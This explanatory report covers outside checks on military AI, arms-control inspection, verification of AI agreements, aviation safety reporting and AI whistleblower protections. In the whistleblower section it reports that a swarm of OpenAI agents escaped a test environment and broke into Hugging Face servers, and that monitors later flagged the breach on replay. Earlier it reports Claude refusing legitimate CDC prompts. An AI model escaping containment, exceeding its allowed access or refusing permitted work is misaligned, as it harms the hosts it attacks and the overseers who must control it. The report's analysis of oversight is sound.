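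Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, also argues on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An army that plans around a tool needs to know it will work. The majority in Washington agreed that the president and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

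The argument is stronger against Anthropic's surveillance exception than against its weapons exception. Whether Claude is reliable enough to fire a weapon is partly a technical question, and Anthropic has useful knowledge of it from training the model, although the Department also tests each version. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question, and building AI models gives a company no special authority to answer it. The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, accepting the two limits would have changed little in practice, and the Department objected to a private company setting them.

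But Huntington did not make the executive the judge of its own legality. When a civilian leader insists that an order is legal and the officer disagrees, he wrote, the officer must accept a court's judgment if a court can rule on the matter. Officers should study the law and decide for themselves only when that is impossible, for instance because there is no time. His theory of obedience therefore depends on someone outside the chain of command being able to decide whether an order is legal.

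Elected US governments ratified the Geneva Conventions in 1955 and later chose not to join Additional Protocol I, so the treaty rules that bind American soldiers were accepted at home rather than imposed from abroad. One could object that voters in 2026 never agreed to them. Their government could withdraw, but a state that gives notice during a war stays bound until peace. Much of the Conventions' value to an operator comes from that delay, because it stops a government from dropping the rules during a war.

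The treaty argument gives weaker support for an outside reviewer. Accepting a rule does not give a foreign body the right to inspect a state's targeting software. The state would have to agree to inspection separately, as states have done in some arms control treaties.

Courts and Congress are also outside the chain of command, and they are domestic institutions. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Hegseth could designate Anthropic only under laws Congress had passed. However, courts and legislatures are slow, and judges often defer to the executive in wartime. Civilian control is compatible with an independent ruling on what the law allows, but it does not ensure that operators can get one in time for a strike.

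### What a supplier's terms can do

A usage restriction in a contract is partly an outside standard, because the military cannot change it without the supplier's consent. But the supplier may consent under pressure. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The military can also change suppliers, as the Department did within hours, so one company's limit lasts only while its competitors insist on it too.

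The restriction also has almost no outside review or enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means. The version of Claude made for national security users records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. The company could complain of a breach or stop supplying new models, but only if it learned of the breach.

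Training gives a supplier more direct influence. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But a model's refusal is a poor guide to whether a request is lawful. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic treated the refusals as a problem to fix, and nobody suggested that the agency had broken the law.

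The supplier's terms may help soldiers least of all. An order can breach a contract and still be lawful, so a drone operator who refused to launch because of Anthropic's usage policy would probably have no defence at a court-martial.

A better-drafted contract could help by specifying the date of the legal texts it relies on, requiring the military to keep records of how it used the model, and letting operators read the restrictions. It could also specify who determines whether a use is unlawful, a question Astral Codex Ten suggested people ask OpenAI. If the customer's own lawyers decide, the customer is interpreting its own promise to the supplier. Naming an arbitrator with access to the classified records would probably protect operators better than forbidding more uses. But the Department would have to accept an outsider's ruling on its own operations, and in 2026 it refused to accept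 two exceptions.

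## How does arms control verification let distrustful parties rely on each other?

New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required each country to let the other's officers inspect its bases. Neither government had to take the other's word, because each expected to notice a serious breach early enough to respond. The US Department of Defense let Russian officers count warheads at its missile and submarine bases for nine years under the treaty, yet in 2026 it refused two conditions from an American software company.

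The War College officer wanted someone outside the American government to check American conduct. The Russian inspectors did that, but they checked only the number and location of weapons.

### From declaration to response

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each side first declared what it had and where, and put a permanent serial number on every missile and heavy bomber.

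The two governments then exchanged data on their weapons, updated it every six months, and notified each other when a weapon changed location or status. Inspectors visited bases to check some of the weapons against the data. They needed the declared figures because a count means little by itself. Finding six warheads on a missile is important if the host declared four.

If the numbers didn't match, the two sides could take the matter to the joint Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. A discrepancy can have an innocent cause, such as a clerical error, and a private meeting lets the inspected country explain it without a public accusation. New START had no court, so a government that found the explanation unconvincing had to decide for itself whether to protest, withhold its own data, deploy more weapons or leave the treaty.

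Both countries also watched each other by satellite. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) traces the promise not to interfere with such monitoring back to a 1972 treaty on missile defences. Some of the notices required by New START made the monitoring easier. Russia had to give 48 hours' warning before a missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that the United States could look for it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

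### An inspection at a missile base

Under New START, each country could make 18 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that up to 10 of these were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the total over about ten years at more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications.

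The inspectors flew to an agreed airport, and within four hours of landing their leader told the hosts in writing which base the team wanted to see. The hosts had 24 hours to take them there, and meanwhile the base had to stop moving the items under inspection.

At a missile base, the hosts declared how many reentry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and looked at it to confirm the number. Because they chose after hearing the declaration, a commander could not prepare a single accurately declared missile for display.

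The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* regulated even small details. Inspectors had to wear civilian clothes, and at least two had to speak the host's language. A site map had to fill about 80% of the height or width of the page. This detail is useful because rivals can easily mistake a small departure from routine for an attempt to hide something.

### What staff give and what they get

The staff at an inspected base had to keep accurate records of individual missiles, interrupt their work at short notice and open a missile for foreign inspectors to examine. They also had to give the inspectors meals, beds and vehicles. Escorts stayed with the inspectors and decided where they could go.

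In return, the staff got a written record that did not depend on their superiors. If an escort thought an inspector had broken the rules and the two could not settle it on the spot, the escort could write an objection in the inspection report and the team leader could reply. Inspectors could record objections to an escort's conduct in the same way. A junior officer later accused of obstruction could point to what both sides had written that day.

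Inspections might also have made it easier to resist an improper order. An officer pressured to report a false warhead count for a missile could answer that the Russians might choose that missile to inspect. This is a guess, since the treaty's public records contain little about conversations inside a base.

New START gave staff no private way to report a violation. A technician who knew of a false declaration would have had to approach inspectors in front of escorts. The inspectors examined missiles but did not assess whether an order to launch them would be legal.

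### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, assigns inspections to a permanent international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A small country with no spy satellites can therefore rely on the same inspectors as a large one.

The OPCW watched its members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a job that ended in July 2023. It also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because some chemicals used for plastics or pesticides can also be used to make weapons. It made 241 such inspections in 2019.

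An AI data centre resembles a chemical plant more than a missile base. Both do mostly legitimate business with equipment that can serve lawful or unlawful ends, and their owners have trade secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this secrecy through managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance under agreed limits that keep them from seeing unrelated secrets.

During the convention's most intrusive inspections, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict the analysis of a sample to whether a listed chemical is present, which keeps the other ingredients secret. It can ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. But a host that denies full access must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way. For example, if it will not let the whole team into a room,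 it might let one inspector in or let the team test the waste water.

Managed access depends on inspectors asking a narrow question, such as whether a pipe contains sarin. The yes-or-no answer reveals little about the owner's products. It is much harder to determine whether an AI model is safe without studying the model.

OPCW inspectors may interview staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. A chemist who knows about a secret production line would have to reveal it in front of the government that ordered it. The interviews are therefore better suited to clearing up technical questions than to finding whistleblowers.

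Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host may not refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no state used this power in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

The convention's penalties are also weak. Syria joined in 2013. After OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons, the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

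### How many items do inspectors need to check?

Inspectors can seldom examine everything. Suppose that a country declares 100 items, that 5 of them break the rules, and that inspectors pick n items at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(95, n) ÷ C(100, n)

C(95, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from the 95 that comply, and C(100, n) is the number of ways to choose n from all 100. With 10 items, the chance of choosing only compliant ones is about 58%, so the chance of finding a violation is about 42%.

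| Items checked | 5 of 100 break the rules | 1 of 100 breaks the rules | 5 violations, all undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% | 0% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 0% |

A modest sample is therefore likely to catch widespread cheating but likely to miss a single violation. This suited New START, because one extra warhead among 1,550 would hardly have changed the balance of power. Sampling would suit a rule on AI less well if one secret model could be dangerous.

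Repeated inspections also raise the chance of catching a cheater. If 5% of a country's missiles carried too many warheads, ten inspections a year of one random missile each would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them in the first year. Over three years the chance would be about 79%, provided the country kept cheating in the same way.

A government might not risk even the 40% chance. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that inspections would help deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover false reports (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). That is plausible, but deterrence is hard to measure because a country that never planned to cheat looks the same as one that inspections deterred.

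The calculation also holds only if inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, checking 10 items finds a violation 23% of the time instead of 42%. Inspectors can count warheads on an open missile fairly easily, but a forbidden capability in software is much harder to spot.

The last column of the table shows the most serious problem. If the five violations are in a warehouse that the country never declared, inspectors could examine every declared item and find none of them.

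### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme before 1991 while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it accounted for. But Iraq was also working on uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a bomb, in places the inspectors did not visit, including other buildings at Tuwaitha.

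The inspectors checked what Iraq had declared, as their rules required. They learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots in June 1991 as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it. Hartwell and Spilman describe a broader trend of IAEA verification requiring more openness over time.

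Chemical inspections have the same weakness. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW's confirmation could still have been accurate, since it covered only what Russia had declared.

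Governments may also disregard accurate inspections. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The inspectors had no power to stop the United States and its allies, which invaded within two weeks and found no such programme either.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In 2022, Russia refused to let them resume, and on February 28, 2023, it declared the treaty suspended and stopped sending data. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid but withheld its own data, then most of its notifications, and stopped admitting Russian inspectors. It continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement (US State Department, 2023).

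Russia promised to keep within the treaty's limits anyway. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows how much the United States could tell without inspections. The department had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the warhead limit, and the department thought Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number for part of the year. The department could not certify that Russia had complied.

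American satellites and other intelligence could evidently rule out a large breach but not a small one. The department claimed only that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty. That is more believable than claiming they would have settled the matter completely, and it fits the sampling arithmetic.

The American response shows how reciprocity can fail. Each side has a reason to admit inspectors because it wants access in return. If one side closes its bases, the other's obvious retaliation is to close its own, and both then know less about each other. A base commander might still believe his own side is within the limits, but no foreign inspector could confirm it.

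New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, the Kremlin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not answer the offer before the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* reports that a week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep discussing a successor. Without a treaty, neither government is obliged to allow the other's inspections or share data on its nuclear forces.

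### Could inspectors verify an agreement on AI?

A trained AI model is easier to hide than a missile because it is a file that someone can copy to another country in minutes. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on the hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

Suppose two rival states agree not to train a model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. They might use the four methods in the table to check each other's compliance. The table's readiness ratings are rough judgments.

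| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns advanced chips, and where | Could start with existing technology | Misses smuggled chips and many that are already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Number of chips, wiring and power use | Possible now if the host agrees | Does not show what the chips are computing |
| Confidential computation | Whether a particular training run followed the rules | Not ready for use between rival states | The host can tamper with the hardware |
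| Staff interviews | Secret projects and false records | Possible now | Staff may be afraid to talk |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access can often replace them. For example, a state that cannot trust a chip to report its own activity can ask to send inspectors to the building that houses it. This makes verification possible sooner, but the obstacle becomes political rather than technical, since a government that will not let a supplier see its prompts is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into the place where it runs them.

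Chip records resemble New START's missile identifiers. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so recording new ones at the factory should be practical. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check some of the serial numbers. The chance of detecting a violation is calculated the same way as for missiles, and these checks have no chance of finding chips at undeclared sites. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a very large site, but a group of smaller ones would be harder to find.

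Even a perfect count of the chips would not show whether the owner was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Confidential computation is meant to solve this by running the program in a protected part of a processor, which produces a signed record of which program ran without showing the data to outsiders. Companies already sell this technology to cloud customers, but a state checking a rival needs much stronger protection against tampering, because the rival owns the building and can open the machines. In October 2025, university researchers used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and a government could do at least as much.

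Inspectors could instead ask the developer to save records during training. They could then choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat them on trusted machines. If the results differed, the developer might have lied about the training, or the two sets of machines might have rounded numbers differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses this replicability problem, the secure storage of sensitive data, and extra tests to catch faked records.

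That study identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms and groups them into six "layers", each of which covers every part of the verification task. The layers include security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on staff, such as whistleblower programmes. With several layers, one can fail without ruining the whole system. If three layers each caught half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch 87.5%. But the failures may be related, since a state determined enough to tamper with its chips would probably also threaten its staff.

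Interviews need no new technology, and a single engineer may know about a training run that no chip record shows. But UN inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 found that many scientists would not speak to them without a government witness or a tape recorder. An AI treaty would need to let staff talk privately and protect them afterwards, or inspectors might hear only the official account.

Even if all four methods worked, they would do little to help the soldier who operates a targeting program. Such a program may run on a small computer in a drone, and an inspection, like a weapons review, can be out of date after the next software update. Inspecting records of how the military used the system may be more realistic, provided that the military cannot alter them.

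Rivals also need a reason to open their data centres to inspectors. Hartwell and Spilman note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated transparency measures only after their arsenals were close to equal in the early 1970s. A country that thinks it is ahead in AI may see inspection as a way for its rival to catch up, while a country that thinks it is behind may suspect that the rules will keep it there.

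### What states have agreed about military AI

States have not agreed to any inspections of military AI. International humanitarian law applies to it, and states are supposed to review new weapons themselves. Beyond that, they have mostly made declarations and promised further talks.

The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the conference did not agree to start them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief still called the result a "significant achievement". The agreement changes nothing for operators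 before 2028 at the earliest, and it may change nothing even then.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed 20 principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes recommendations to assess risks before using a system and to document decisions so that investigators can later establish who was responsible. Such records could give an outside reviewer something to inspect, but the declaration is not legally binding and creates no reviewer.

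More countries joined later, and an undated list published with the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit series, has 45 names. Neither the United States nor China is on it. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that both countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and the United States endorsed the second summit's in 2024. The declaration omits a proposal by the summit's expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

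At the summit, the Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn. They want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries won't observe any. Verification could reduce that fear by showing each government what the others are doing, but the declaration does not provide for it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the abstract language of "responsibility" in such initiatives can obscure duties that states already have under international law.

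The United States and China reached an understanding on military AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's televised account of it. He said in one sentence both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule is broader. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break it but might comply with the second.

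Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work. An American drone operator who thought an order violated the agreement would have no text to show a superior. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was also hard to verify, but the White House put it in a statement, as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

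## Do front-line workers tell outsiders what they do not tell their superiors?

Arms inspectors usually interview a country's technicians with government officials in the room, but American aviation workers can write to an outsider in private. They have sent more than 2.3 million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. AI companies have no comparable system. In the best-known disputes at these companies, staff told their superiors first and went outside when that failed.

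### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the reporting system's newsletter, says this airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

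The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following spring. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". It therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

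### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, but nobody is hurt. She reports it to NASA on a form with a strip at the top that identifies her. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may phone her for details. If she has described an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without her name, to an organisation that can deal with it. NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt, removes everything that could identify her, and destroys the original report. An anonymous version may go into a database that anyone can search.

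The pilot gains two protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not use her report against her. And if it learns of the climb in another way, such as from radar, it may record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence, as long as she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule by accident
- the incident did not involve a crime, a crash or signs that she is unfit to fly
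- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the past five years
- she can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it

NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes, which it sends to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which it sends to the FAA and crash investigators. A mechanic who reports sabotage gets no anonymity. Only the FAA promises not to punish people for reporting, so an airline that worked out which pilot wrote a report could still discipline that pilot. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

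### What the reports achieve

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of the reports, while mechanics sent 3%. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts in 50 years, about one for every 280 reports.

Some alerts lead to quick repairs. After one in 2023 about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, including take-off and landing. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. Better aircraft and training have also made flying safer, so its safety record can't show how much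 ASRS contributed.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much workers hide from their bosses. Airlines can forward copies of their internal reports to NASA, so managers had already seen some of the 2.3 million reports. Other reporters may care more about protection than about sharing a lesson. The FAA warns that people who have broken a rule may file a report to reduce their culpability, although it thinks this is becoming less common.

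The War College officer wanted an outsider to ensure compliance with the law, which ASRS also could not do. It has no authority to correct a problem, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA does not verify the reports. Pilots seem to use ASRS because it is separate from punishment. This is hard to confirm because they get a neutral recipient, confidentiality and a waiver of penalties together. Offering some pilots confidentiality without the waiver would show how much the waiver matters.

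A system modeled on ASRS might work less well at an AI company. The pilot in the example is reporting her own mistake, and her report is still useful without her name or her airline's. An engineer who thinks managers are about to release a dangerous model is accusing someone else, and the report is of little use unless it identifies the model. If only ten people know about the test that worried the engineer, removing the engineer's name will not hide who wrote the report.

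### Inside first, then outside

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to learn what motivates them and how the process unfolds. They conclude that a government office for AI whistleblowers would be more effective if it paid them, protected them and let them report anonymously. ASRS offers protection and anonymity but no payment, which suggests that money matters less when reporters have little to lose than when they risk a career and a fortune in shares, as an AI engineer may.

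All 30 people in the study had spoken up, so it can't show how many of their colleagues noticed the same problem and said nothing, or whether a reward would have persuaded those colleagues to speak up.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, looked at six publicly known cases in the technology industry. It reports that all six people tried internal channels before going outside, and that every company changed something as a result. One was Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher. Her manager had approved her research on AI ethics, but executives blocked its publication and she was pushed out. AIWI says the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. In another case, the product stayed on the market but the company updated some of its safety features.

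Six out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds because public cases leave out the internal reports that worked, since a worker whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to go outside. They also leave out many of the outside reports that failed, since a worker whom everyone ignores seldom becomes well known. The six cases still count against the idea that whistleblowers typically bypass their superiors.

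A more recent case shows how an internal warning can fail. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, who relied on the New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter.

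OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after a breach know what to look for, so this result may overstate how well the monitors work. Still, the result suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness that the company could have fixed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety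 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of a mistake by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks.

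OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, so an outsider can't tell whether it punished a leak or a legitimate conversation. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also fear the firings have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. The firings could have that effect even if they were justified, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what they must avoid.

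Most accusations of retaliation are hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation.

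### What the law protects

AI company staff were asking for protection before any of these firings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

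The law has since moved part of the way. The table simplifies the position in three jurisdictions.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A serious danger from a "catastrophic" risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
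| US federal law | Depends on the statute, with none specific to AI as of August 2026 | Particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud | Depends on the statute |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who predicted the Hugging Face breach might not have been able to show a risk that large. The employee could have had a better case by showing that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. A contractor or salesperson who found the same problem would not be covered by the law's whistleblower protections.

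The EU's rules cover more people, but they protect only reports of breaches, so they don't protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act does not address. It is also unclear how much the rules would help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer fires them under American law.

US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That standard already protects government employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard to California's threshold because workers can rarely show in advance that a risk would kill more than 50 people.

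A separate law protects American soldiers who report concerns to inspectors general or members of Congress. A soldier who took the same concern to a foreign inspector would have much less legal protection.

These laws are mostly designed for reports to a government, and none clearly protects an AI employee who speaks to a private evaluator such as METR. An engineer who trusts an outside auditor more than management may therefore have less protection when talking to the auditor than to the attorney general.

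### Company channels

Four AI developers told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that their whistleblowing policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Their answers don't show how managers apply these policies. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both updated their procedures, but also that they and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections.

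Staff may still distrust an internal channel because of who runs it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that reports at OpenAI went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on firing whistleblowers would do little to reassure someone who fears dull assignments and missed promotions.

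### What AI workers say in surveys

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares.

The question behind the headline result covered concerns about a system's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who let a colleague's exaggerated sales claim pass would count. A worker who said nothing in a meeting could also have written to a manager afterwards. The figure also doesn't measure whether workers told outsiders. Fear of being blacklisted may even discourage outside reports more than internal ones, since other employers are more likely to hear about outside reports.

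Managers may not realise that staff are holding back. In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses that use AI, 90% of the executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Most of these businesses were customers of AI developers, so their staff may have had different concerns from an engineer at OpenAI.

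AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that addresses this question more directly. It is open to staff at six leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asks what stops people speaking up, which channels they know of and how companies evaluate their concerns. To check that anonymous respondents work at these companies, AIWI asks about trivial details only insiders would know. It promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious engineer might notice the contradiction and decide not to respond. People with a grievance also have more reason to take part than people whose manager listened.

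Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, also co-wrote the Fortune article on the OpenAI dismissals and the proposal to Congress. Much of the published evidence on AI whistleblowers therefore comes from people who campaign on their behalf. A survey run by a university alone, with a random sample and the companies' cooperation, would be more convincing, though staff might trust it less if their employers helped run it.

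### Leaks, missing context and weaker internal channels

AI companies have argued that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets, and a description of a new training method could indeed be worth a great deal to a competitor. The risk depends on who receives the report. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, an advocacy brief, argues that a well-designed law can protect trade secrets, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System has kept its reporters' identities secret for five decades. That record is only partly reassuring, because an AI company's research is worth more to a spy than a pilot's name.

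Staff who lack a channel they trust may also go to the press, where the company cannot control what comes out. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly in September 2026 about AI escaping human control, and that lawmakers called for new rules. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Researchers would need to interview such people to learn whether they would still have called a reporter if a confidential government office had been available.

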